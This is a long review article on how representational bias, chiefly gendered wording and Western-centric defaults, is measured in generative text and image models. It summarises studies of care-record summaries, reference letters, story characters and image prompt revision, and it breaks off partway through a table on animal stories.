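# Gendered language and Western-centric images in generative AI: how bias is measured and what reduces it

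## What representational bias is and where it enters generated text and images

Representational bias in generative AI is a systematic skew in who appears in the text and images that models produce, or in how models describe or depict a group. It includes gendered language, such as different wording for a woman and a man when the facts are the same, and Western-centric imagery, such as an American-looking room when the prompt asks for "a living room" and names no country. Gender has received the most attention. *Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (Elsharif, Alzubaidi and Agus, 2025) reviewed 58 studies of image models, 53 of which dealt with gender.

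Social care services in the US and UK have begun to use language models to summarise case notes, and the wording of these summaries can differ by gender. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took real notes on older people from a London local authority, swapped the gender in a copy of each, and had several models summarise both versions. In one pair of summaries from Gemma, a model Google released in 2024, the man and the woman are both 84 and live alone. The man has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman's summary reads "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any of Rickman's measures, so the bias depends on the model used.

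In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent OpenAI's DALL-E 3 a short request in Arabic for a person doing sports in Egypt. Before drawing anything, the system expanded the request to describe a runner on the bank of the Nile in Cairo, with the pyramids in the background. A later OpenAI system, asked for a lawyer in Finland, added snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag. Each of these scenes is plausible on its own. Whether they show bias depends on what the system draws across a few hundred images.

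### Kinds of harm

Both cases are examples of representational harm, in which a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it, or leaves it out. Neither directly causes allocational harm, in which a system denies some people opportunities or resources, such as a job, a care visit or money. But representational harm can lead to allocational harm. Councils allocate care by need, so a summary that plays down a woman's needs may result in her getting less care. Rickman measured only the wording, though, and an in-person assessment normally takes place between the notes and the decision.

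Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, distinguish a system's behaviour from its effects on the world. They reserve the word "harm" for the effect, which they describe as the entrenchment of a social hierarchy, in which some groups have more power, status or resources than others. Counting the words or faces in a system's output therefore measures its behaviour, and experiments with people are needed to find out whether that output changes how they think or act.

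Corvi and colleagues define stereotyping as treating the members of a group as alike and as different from everyone else, and treating a shared trait, even a flattering one, as a sign of membership. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked language models for biographies and personas in 63 occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender. Words like "empathy" and "yoga" appeared more often in the texts about women across many occupations, and "basketball" appeared more often in the texts about men. A single biography of an empathetic engineer isn't a stereotype, because the skew appears only across many texts.

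Erasure is the near-absence of a group from output where it could have appeared. Because absence is hard to prove, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, ask anyone who alleges erasure to identify what is missing, the material the output should have reflected, a better output for comparison, and the social or historical pattern that makes the omission matter. The source material matters because a translation, for example, cannot erase something the original did not contain. The biographies from Mickel and colleagues meet these requirements fairly well. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 generated no biographies of non-binary people in any of the 63 occupations. About 1.6% of the US population identifies as non-binary, and at that rate about 200 of the roughly 12,600 biographies from each model would have been about non-binary people.

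A default is what a model produces when the prompt leaves gender, country or culture open. Defaults are unavoidable because a picture of a couple has to show a particular couple. Given only the prompt "a couple", Google's Imagen 4 wrote a description of a man in a linen shirt and a woman in a white sundress embracing on a beach at sunset. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, a small study of older models, Porikli and Porikli (2025) gave the image model Flux-1 the prompt "people getting married" and got mostly white people in Western settings.

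Flattening reduces a culture to a few markers that recur whatever the subject. For Swiss and Nordic settings, Urman and colleagues found that the ten most distinctive added words, including "snow", "alpine" and "chalet", appeared in 77–96% of rewritten prompts, on topics from policing to advertising. They distinguish flattening from stereotyping, and count a narrow vocabulary as a stereotype only when it matches a recognisable cliché.

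### From prompt to output

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It assigns a probability to every token that could follow the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "Mr Smith has a", the word "complex" may be somewhat more likely than after "Mrs Smith has a", and over hundreds of summaries a small difference like this becomes a measurable skew. Early choices also affect later ones. Gemma opened the women's summaries with a phrase like "The text describes" more often than the men's, and a summary that begins that way goes on to describe a document instead of the person.

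Picture-making has more stages. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, outline the core of a typical system, and commercial products wrap further steps around it:

1. A filter checks the request and may refuse it.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt, usually at greater length. This is prompt revision, and users typically cannot turn it off.
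3. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that capture which words and images tend to go together.
4. The image generator starts from random noise, in a compressed format, and works it step by step into a picture, with the encoder's numbers as its guide.
5. A decoder expands the result into pixels, and another filter checks the picture before the user sees it.

Newer products separate these stages less clearly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation built into the language model GPT-4o, whereas the DALL-E models were separate. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before generating an image. More processing now happens between the user's prompt and the image, and some of it is getting harder to inspect. Urman and colleagues had to drop xAI's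 system from their study because, from about March 2026, it returned an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt.

Bias can enter at almost any of these points, beginning with the training data. If most wedding photographs on the web come from a few countries, a model trained on the web will draw weddings like those. The model may also exaggerate imbalances in its data. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, although women made up 25% of the training set. They add that the compressed format may discard skin tones or cultural details that were rare in training. This is plausible, but they support it more with argument than with evidence.

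Captions can bias an image model even when its training photographs are balanced. The model learns from pictures paired with text, and people tend to mention what strikes them as unusual. If captions say "female engineer" for women but just "engineer" for men, the model will learn to associate "engineer" with men. Similarly, if captions say "Indian wedding" for a wedding in India but just "wedding" for one in Ohio, the model would learn to associate "wedding" with American weddings.

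Filters can introduce bias both before and after training. Before training, developers remove unwanted material, and a filter that removes more pictures of one group changes the makeup of the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filters for personal information and explicit content but does not break down whom they remove. Its published evaluations count policy violations such as hateful or sexual images but do not measure who appears when the prompt does not specify. After training, filters determine which requests are allowed. DALL-E 3 refused 72% of Urman and colleagues' political prompts about China and under 17% of those about English-speaking countries. Studies that examine only finished images miss these refusals.

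Developers then tune a model after its first training by rewarding the answers they prefer. This tuning can reverse a bias. Earlier language models associated male-dominated jobs with men, but the models that Mickel and colleagues tested wrote about women more often than men in most occupations, and the tendency was stronger in the newer models. Mickel and colleagues suspect that the change was a deliberate correction, but OpenAI has not published enough about its training for outsiders to check.

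Prompt revision can also make images more diverse or more stereotyped. DALL-E 3 turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle Eastern toddler. It seems to have followed an instruction to diversify very literally. The same step put the pyramids behind the Egyptian runner, and controlled comparisons have since shown that such rewriting causes stereotyped pictures.

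The last place bias can enter is the user's prompt. The prompt's language can change the result, and so can one extra word. Most people don't specify gender, so the model uses its default.

### Which yardstick

To call a set of pictures biased, an auditor needs a reference distribution to compare them with. The choice of reference can determine the result before any pictures are generated.

Suppose an auditor requests 100 pictures of people in one profession, and annotators see 80 men and 20 women. (They record perceived gender because the people in generated pictures have no gender identity to check.) Compared with equal shares, the set has 30 too many men. If official statistics put the profession at 82% men, a figure invented for this example, the model is two points off, and an auditor who tolerates five points will pass it. If the official figure were 92%, the same pictures would show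 too few men, and the model would be criticised for favouring women.

| Yardstick | Men expected | Gap | Alignment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 30 points too many | 0.1800 |
| Workforce, invented figure A | 82% | 2 points too few | 0.0008 |
| Workforce, invented figure B | 92% | 12 points too few | 0.0288 |

The last column uses a formula from *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026), which applies it to skin tone. The score is the sum, across groups, of the squared difference between the observed share *p* and the target share *q*: Σ(*p* − *q*)². Squaring removes the sign, so the score shows how far a model is from the target but not which groups it over-represents.

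Chance also affects the measured rate. If 80 of 100 sampled pictures show men, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. That range excludes 50% and 92%, but it is too wide to show that the model stays within five points of 82%. A thousand pictures with the same split would narrow the range to roughly 77.5–82.5%, which is enough to show this. Smith and colleagues found that researchers commonly set a target and measure how far the model is from it without deciding how large a gap is acceptable.

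Choosing a benchmark for bias means taking a view of what pictures are for. Requiring equal shares for every group treats a picture of a surgeon as a statement about who could be one, regardless of who has been one in the past. That is appealing for a school poster but absurd for a historical picture. Google apologised after a version of its Gemini model responded to a request for an American Founding Father with images of people who looked Black, Asian or Indigenous.

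Using workforce statistics as the benchmark means judging a generated image by how accurately it describes the current workforce. This suits a news illustration, but it also reproduces the effects of past exclusion, and researchers must choose which country's statistics to use. Mickel and colleagues used US labour figures and acknowledge that these may not fit the rest of the world.

One way to judge an image is by the expectations of the people it depicts, such as whether someone from Lagos would recognise a picture as a wedding. Official statistics don't record these expectations, so researchers have to ask people. Most participants in *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of how image models depict cultures, objected to Western defaults. Some accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default, provided it is not always Western, and participants suggested offering pictures from several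 cultures at once. Local expectations can also be unjust. If people in one place expect every judge to be a man, a model that draws only men meets this standard. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) raises the related concern that making language models less Western may reinforce harmful practices.

Nizam and Davis let the user declare a target, which might be uniform, American or global, and then report how closely the images match it. This makes the disagreement over targets explicit but doesn't resolve it, because someone still has to choose a default for when the user declares none. Their own experiments default to global statistics, and use equal shares across six skin types when the language model that looks up the figures cannot find any with confidence.

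These benchmarks all concern who appears. In the model-written biographies Mickel and colleagues studied, women exceeded both 50% and their share of the US workforce in most occupations, but the models still described them in different terms from men. For wording, the natural comparison is the same text about the other gender, as in Rickman's paired notes. One such measure, the agency gap, is the share of sentences about achievement and leadership in texts about men minus the share in texts about women.

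### What "Western" means

"Western-centric" can mean centred on the United States, on English-speaking countries, or on rich countries in general, and each meaning calls for a different test. If a model's default living room is American, the model should have trouble depicting a French one. If the default is a living room in any rich country, the model should depict living rooms in both Paris and Seoul easily but do worse on poor homes than on rich ones, perhaps even within a single city.

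The evidence so far favours the narrower readings. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) cites earlier work in which models favoured American values and artefacts even over those of other Western countries. Urman and colleagues compared each system's rewritten prompt for a named country with its rewritten prompt for no country, and scored the difference in meaning, where zero means no difference. Prompts for the United States differed least from those with no country, scoring 0.21–0.31 across three systems, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24–0.35. Finland, a rich Western country, was among those that differed most, scoring up to 0.47, slightly above the Middle Eastern and North African settings. Averaging Finland and the United States into one "Western" score would hide the main result. However, the prompts for Finland were in Finnish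 or Swedish, so language may account for part of the difference.

Some researchers break Western-centric bias into separate dimensions. The acronym WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, and a model can score differently on each. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, GPT-3.5 was closest to WEIRD countries, especially on the Western and Democratic dimensions, while the open model BLOOM was furthest from them, especially on Western and Industrialized. For images, *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) sorts 209 countries by World Bank region and by income group, so an analyst can test whether wealth or geography better predicts how a model depicts people.

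The tests used to measure bias may also favour Western perspectives. Elsharif and colleagues found this in the benchmarks in their field. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that models from the US, Europe and China all scored on the "self-expressive" side of a well-known map of cultural values, where Western populations tend to sit, even though the Chinese models had trained heavily on Chinese text. The study attributes the pattern less to training data than to the test, which consisted of ten survey questions in English. It leaves open whether the result would hold in another language.

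## Text experiments that change one gender cue and compare the wording

A paired-prompt test changes one cue in a prompt, such as a name or a pronoun, keeps the rest the same, and compares what the model writes. Social scientists first used the method on people. In 2004 Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers thousands of invented job applications, and those with white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The researchers assigned the names themselves, so differences between the applicants could not explain the gap. The method suits language models even better, because a researcher can send a model the same request a thousand times, whereas an employer who receives the same application twice may get suspicious.

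### What equal treatment would mean

The design rests on a condition called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined and Rickman applied to care notes:

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | A = a, X = x), for every y

Here *A* is the protected attribute (such as gender), *X* is everything else known about the person, and *Ŷ* is the model's output. The arrow means "set to". Each possible output should be exactly as likely for a woman as for a man with the same history.

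The condition compares probabilities because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, whatever the user's name. If researchers compare one reply to a woman with one reply to a man, a quarter of the pairs will look sexist, with education for her and engineering for him. Another quarter will show the opposite. A single striking pair is therefore weak evidence of bias, because such pairs appear even when the name has no effect.

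When a model writes a long text such as a summary, it almost never produces the same one twice, so researchers cannot estimate how likely each version is. Instead, they measure chosen features of the text, and they can find differences only in those features.

Some facts also have no counterpart for the other gender. Rickman removed notes that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence, because changing the pronouns would not have produced a comparable case. This method therefore cannot test how models treat such cases. Nearly all the experiments below compare only women and men, so they don't show how models write about non-binary people.

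### Ways to measure a difference in wording

The simplest way to measure gendered wording is to count words from a list. Gaucher, Friesen and Kay (2011) compiled lists of masculine-coded words, such as "competitive" and "dominant", and feminine-coded words about cooperation and support. They found more of the masculine words in job advertisements for male-dominated occupations, and showed that such wording lowered women's sense that they would belong in the job. Lists are easy to check and reuse, but they don't account for context. "Competitive salary" counts as masculine wording even though it describes the pay. A sentence like "she rebuilt the department from nothing" is missed because it contains no listed word.

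An odds ratio shows which words are used more for one gender than the other. Suppose "warm" makes up 10 of every 1,000 adjectives in letters about men and 30 of every 1,000 in letters about women. The odds are 10/990 for men and 30/970 for women, and dividing the first by the second gives about 0.33, which means "warm" is used more for women. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means the word is used more for men. The ratio is unreliable for rare words, because one or two extra uses can double it.

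Sentiment tools score how positive or negative a text is. Rickman tested three of them on the care notes before any model had summarised them. One tool, based on the language model DistilBERT, gave different scores to notes that differed only in gender, so Rickman excluded it as biased. The other two, Regard and SiEBERT, passed this check, but their scores on the summaries correlated at only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. As summaries got longer, Regard rated them more positive and SiEBERT more negative. It is also unclear what a positive care record would be, since a positive sentence such as "She manages well" could lead to someone losing a care visit.

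An agency classifier is a small language model that labels whole sentences as agentic or communal. To build one, Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, used GPT-3.5 to write an agentic and a communal version of each sentence in a set taken from Wikipedia biographies. They had two people check the labels, then trained the classifier on the results. It labelled 91.69% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 66.49% for an earlier classifier and 46.65% for word lists.

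Word lists scored 46.65%, worse than a coin toss. Labelling every sentence communal would give the same score, since 174 of the 373 test sentences were communal, and most sentences probably contained no listed word. Lists are therefore nearly useless for labelling a single sentence, though they can still detect a skew across thousands of texts. The classifier's score may overstate its accuracy on real letters, because GPT-3.5 wrote each test sentence to be either communal or agentic. Real letters include sentences that are neither, such as "I have known her since 2019", and the classifier still has to choose one of the two labels.

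The agency gap puts these labels to use. Suppose a model writes two letters of 20 sentences each from the same facts, one about a man and one about a woman, with these invented results:

| | Agentic sentences | Communal sentences | Agentic minus communal |
|---|---|---|---|
| His letter | 13 (65%) | 7 (35%) | 30 points |
| Her letter | 9 (45%) | 11 (55%) | −10 points |
| His minus hers | 20 points | −20 points | 40 points |

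The agency gap is 65% minus 45%, or 20 percentage points. Wan and Chang report the figure in the last column, which is always twice the agency gap when every sentence must be classed as agentic or communal. Two letters are too few to show bias. If every sentence in both had the same 55% chance of being agentic, a gap of at least 20 points in either direction would still occur about a quarter of the time.

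### Reference letters, biographies and reviews

The best-known early experiment, whose results are now dated, is in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first asked ChatGPT to write 120 reference letters from little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. ChatGPT described Kelly, a student, as a "well-liked member" of her academic community and Joseph as a "natural leader". Agentic words were more common in letters for men (odds ratio 1.18), and communal words were slightly more common in letters for women (0.91).

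In the main experiment, the models received a full biography, with the name and gender swapped. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca, an open model, produced 4,228. Both models wrote a higher share of agentic sentences about men, and the difference was too consistent to be chance (*t* = 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca). But *t* grows with the number of letters, so it is a poor measure of the difference's size. If half of ChatGPT's letters were about men, the difference was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small enough that a reader would struggle to spot it in any one letter.

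This experiment used the earlier classifier that scored 66.49%. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real gap, but the classifier could create a false one if it reacted to the word "she". The word counts were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. "Warm" was among the ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters about women, but "kind", "humble" and "generous" were among the top ten for men.

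Wan and colleagues also separated the sentences that the biography did not support. In ChatGPT's letters about women, these unsupported sentences were less agentic than the letters as a whole, so some of the bias came from details the model invented.

Wan and Chang extended the test to a set of 5,400 prompts they call the Language Agency Bias Evaluation. The prompts ask for biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters, and each states the person's race and gender. The table gives their results for three models from 2023 and 2024, halved to convert them to agency gaps in percentage points.

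| Type of text | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Comparison texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 4.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 5.1 (written by people) |
| Professor reviews | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.8 | 0.9 (written by students) |
| Reference letters | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.3 (written by models from full biographies) |

Wan and Chang's conclusion that models are more biased than people holds for the reviews, but human-written biographies had a wider gap than those of two of the three models. The letters have no human comparison because real reference letters are private. Wan and Chang instead used letters that models had written from full biographies in the 2023 study, so the last row may show that the gap shrinks when a model has more facts to work with. The human texts also describe different real people, so part of their gap may come from differences in those people's careers.

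Within every racial group, texts about men were more agentic than texts about women, and race made the differences larger. The reviews by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were least agentic when they described Black women.

Wan and colleagues cite research linking gendered wording in human-written letters to men's greater success in getting medical residencies. But nobody made a decision based on the model-written letters, and these experiments cannot show whether such wording carries over to people who write with a model's help, such as students.

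### Summaries of care records

A model summarising a document has all the facts, so it should have less room for stereotypes. Rickman took records on 3,046 older people and selected social workers' accounts of their needs that were 200 to 500 words long. Llama 3 corrected each account's spelling and punctuation, then wrote a version with the gender swapped. Rickman discarded any pair that differed in number of sentences or in words per sentence, excluding gendered words from the word count.

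This left 617 accounts, 361 of them originally about women. Four models each summarised both versions of every account at six maximum lengths, producing 48 summaries per account and 29,616 in total. These summaries form 14,808 pairs, though press reports mistakenly gave the number of pairs as 29,616.

Two of the models, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, dated from 2019 and served as benchmarks. They sometimes included different facts for each gender. In one case BART ended a woman's summary by saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", a sentence missing from the man's. Gemma showed more differences than either, and they were mostly in how it worded the same facts:

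| Gemma's summaries | About women | About men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Health terms were only 5–8% more common in summaries of men, but Gemma described men's problems more directly. It wrote that one man had had delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but used "health complications" in the woman's version. It described a man as "unable to access the community", but said the woman could manage her daily activities "despite" her mobility and memory problems. Both sentiment tools rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive.

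To check whether Gemma's summaries exaggerated men's illnesses instead of playing down women's, Rickman searched all of them for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original notes. The search found just 18 cases, most of them in summaries about women, so the summaries were omitting women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men. The word "able" does not fit the pattern, because it was also more common for men (848 uses against 689).

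Rickman compared thousands of words, and some were bound to differ by chance. Rickman therefore counted a word only if it passed two statistical tests, one of them corrected for the number of comparisons. This reduces false positives but can miss differences that matter. For example, BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. The difference was not statistically significant, but a single such remark could change how a social worker sees someone.

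Llama 3 showed no gender difference, but it had also rewritten the notes to swap the gender, so it was summarising its own prose. The test would be worth repeating with another tool making the swaps. On about 400 synthetic notes, Gemma still showed differences and Llama 3 still did not. Both were small versions of 2024 models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the finding does not apply to what a council might buy today.

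### Persuasive messages to women and men

Much newer models still write differently for women and men when they have more freedom. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They changed the recipient's gender in prompts such as one for a message asking "my female / male coworker" to swap lunch shifts. They used 150 prompts for personal messages and 150 for political arguments.

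GPT-4o then compared the two replies in each pair on 19 qualities, such as warmth, directness and appeals to emotion, using a scale from −3 to 3. It scored each pair twice, once in each order, and Pauli and colleagues averaged the scores to cancel out any bias toward the reply shown first.

In every model, messages to women were broadly more affectionate, polite and communal, while messages to men were more direct and agentic. When the prompt asked for help persuading a sibling to learn a language, Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother that it could be "a game-changer" for their careers and to a sister that it would be a chance to spend quality time together. GPT-5 had a larger total gap than the older GPT-4.1 in the personal messages, so newer models are not always less biased. GPT-5, its smaller version and Claude refused many requests for political arguments, and Pauli and colleagues left these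 models out of that half of the study.

These results may overstate what happens in ordinary use. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, warn that tightly designed tests can reveal what the researchers are looking for. Few people would write "my female coworker" when asking for help with a shift swap, and the unusual detail may push the model to tailor the message to her gender. The judge may also be biased, since an opening like "Hey bro" reveals who the message is for.

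### A user's name in ChatGPT

People seldom tell a chatbot their gender, but it may have access to their name. ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats when Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in 2024. They took 1.1 million English prompts from paying users and generated new replies to the first message of each chat, as if the user had a typically male or typically female name.

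Another model judged whether the two replies together formed a harmful stereotype, such as advising John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse. At first the researchers told this judge which reply had gone to which gender, and it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did the same when they swapped the labels, so its judgments contradicted each other. They then hid the labels and asked the judge to work out which reply would stereotypically go to which gender.

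The final score subtracts chance. For each prompt *x*:

h(x) = P(harmful stereotype) − P(the same stereotype in reverse)

In the earlier example of education and engineering projects, both probabilities are 25%, so the score is zero. Averaged over a random sample of prompts, the score was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2% on requests to write a story, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of replies to women and men. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the judge agreed with human raters on gender more than 90% of the time.

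Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers, accounts for much of this low rate. Across four models and tasks, the finished versions had roughly 3 to 12 times less bias than the same models before that stage. When asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both users that the answer is 11.

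A rate of one in a thousand is reassuring for most requests, but it depends on what researchers ask and count. The average includes many prompts where a name could hardly matter, such as a division problem. It also leaves out differences that the judge considered harmless, such as giving users with female names more stories with female protagonists. By contrast, *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) repeatedly rewrites its test questions to find the topics where bias is most likely, such as parental care. This method is good for finding problems but gives little indication of how often users run into them. Names may also matter more when a model makes up a person's details, as in a study of AI-written résumés by Guilbeault and colleagues.

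OpenAI made the name test part of its standard evaluations. It listed the test in the GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026 and kept it in the GPT-5.6 card. Outside researchers cannot repeat the original study, which used private chats, but they can run a similar test on their own prompts because Eloundou and colleagues published the instructions that pass a user's name to the model.

### When the writing style is the cue

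Changing only the name misses differences in how users write. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version used features that linguists have found more often in women's English, including hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" in place of "I", and the other removed them. Four models then answered both versions.

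Replies to the women-associated version tended to use shorter words and a less formal style, and were easier to read. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications, and weak for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. Word counts differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails, although the paper's abstract describes the replies as shorter.

The models were not just copying the user's style. The women-associated prompts had at least seven times as many politeness markers as the others, yet the replies to both were equally polite. Prompt complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in reply complexity.

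Van Koevering and Field then told the model to sign off with a common male or female name. The name made no significant difference, while style had about as strong an effect as before. This result is compatible with the reference-letter studies, because those measured agency rather than readability, and a name in a signature is a weaker cue than the gender of the person a letter describes.

Whether the style effect is a bias against women is harder to say. Human raters agreed that 57 of 60 rewritten prompts kept the original task, but the rewrites exaggerate how people write, since only 5.1% of sentences in the real chats contained a hedge and 0.66% a tag question. The new wording can also change what the user seems to want. "Let's compose an email together" sounds like the start of a conversation, and in the example that Van Koevering and Field print, the model's reply opens with a friendly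 offer of help before the draft. Such openings would make a reply easier to read even if the email stayed the same. Plainer language may also improve the email itself.

Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use writing style as a proxy for gender. Their evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. In a small Llama model, the probes identified the prompt's style with 98.8% accuracy and the name's gender with 71.7%, and both were most accurate at the same layer. But the two signals were largely independent within that layer, so the model may be responding to hedges without linking them to women. In either case, people who hedge would get different replies, whatever their gender.

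Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, created 40 job postings, half with agentic wording and half with communal wording, and checked them against the word lists by Gaucher and colleagues. They had six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, act as a recruiter and rate from 1 to 10 how well each job suited a candidate. The candidates had identical qualifications and differed only in the label "Male" or "Female".

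| Candidate | Agentic postings | Communal postings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

The difference was significant for women but not for men, and Kitahara and Yamaguchi conclude that agentic language lowers women's scores. The averages also support another reading, because women scored only 0.13 points below men for agentic jobs but 0.42 points above them for communal ones. Most of the gap between the genders therefore comes from models scoring women higher for jobs like patient care coordinator. That is also a stereotype, but removing agentic words from advertisements would not fix it. A significant result for women and a non-significant one for men also do not prove that the two groups differ, and researchers would need to test that difference directly.

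The text of the postings mattered more than the job titles. With the titles removed, the difference for women was still 0.69 points, and with only the titles shown there was no significant effect. Of the six models, only DeepSeek-R1 (in a 7-billion-parameter version), Gemma 3 and Phi 3 individually showed a significant difference for women. When the models played a job-seeker instead of a recruiter, the effect on women disappeared. Models playing women rated their interest in agentic jobs at 8.35 and in communal jobs at 8.47.

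## What models write when the prompt leaves details open

Most people who ask a chatbot for a story about a carpenter don't say whether the carpenter is a man or a woman. Paired-prompt tests always supply a gender cue, so they show how a model reacts to information it often doesn't get. Mickel and colleagues left gender out of their main prompts for this reason. Open prompts also hide the purpose of the test better, which is why Chen and colleagues asked only for the opening of a story.

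Prompts that state a gender can be realistic, though, since a parent may well ask for a bedtime story "for my daughter". *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,873 stories that 16 models wrote for daughters and sons. Words about agency were 8.5% more frequent in the sons' stories, and words about warmth and connection were 6.7% less frequent. The team tested stories directly because Lum and colleagues had found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and bias in realistic long texts.

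With an open prompt, researchers can study who appears as well as how the model describes them. A paired-prompt test covers only the description, because the researcher has already decided who appears. But open prompts give researchers less control, because the model sets a character's gender along with everything else. If its female engineers are younger than its male ones, researchers can't tell whether the gender led to the age. They also have to infer each character's gender from the text. Chen and colleagues used names, and their method agreed with human labels for 98.77% of 3,000 stories.

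### People at work

Chen and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for the opening of a story about a person in each of 106 occupations, and repeated each request 75 times. Women were typically the main character in 65% to just over 80% of a model's stories. They made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in five. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, had written about men 82% of the time.

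The order of the jobs still followed stereotypes. For each model, Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most male to most female, then compared that ranking with people's ratings of how masculine each job seems and with the actual US workforce. They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All ten models matched the ratings more closely than the workforce. The difference was small for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54) and larger for Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.46 against 0.34). Some of the difference may arise because the workforce statistics combine jobs that the ratings keep apart, such as "writer" and "author".

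Like Mickel and colleagues, Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra women come from post-training, the tuning that follows a model's first training. Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4o cannot settle this, because the two models differ in almost every respect. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) ran a better test in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They used OLMo 3, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published a copy from each stage of training, and asked each copy for stories about workers in 15 occupations.

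After the first stage of tuning, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the untuned model. They were 2.77 times as high after the second stage and 3.14 times after the third. If half of the untuned model's characters were women, the share after the third stage would be 76%. The three figures' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the rise from stage to stage is less certain than the overall rise. The untuned model also needed a differently worded prompt, which may explain part of the increase after the first stage.

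Post-training is only part of the explanation, because in nearly all of 84 occupations, even the untuned OLMo 3 wrote about a higher share of women than the US workforce has. Gadhia and colleagues also could not trace the increase to the data used in the first stage of tuning, where female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones and mentions of the 15 jobs leaned male. Tuning left the stereotypes in place. Across all the copies, the odds of a female character were about eight times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and less than a hundredth as high for a carpenter as for an artist.

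### Talking animals

Stories about animals give a very different result. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a line in which an animal says "I must go to the river" and then arrives. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Repeating each combination 50 times produced 23,800 stories. Software then identified which pronouns referred to the animal.

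Of the characters, 57.2% had no gender, 40.6% were masculine and 2.2% were feminine. For those without a gender, the models either used a neutral pronoun, nearly always "it" (38.2% of all stories), or used no pronoun and repeated a name such as "the bear" (19%). Only two stories used "they" for a single animal.

Finkley and colleagues took their human baseline from an earlier survey in which 1,327 people continued almost the same line. The table's last column excludes characters without a gender.

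| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or ungendered | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
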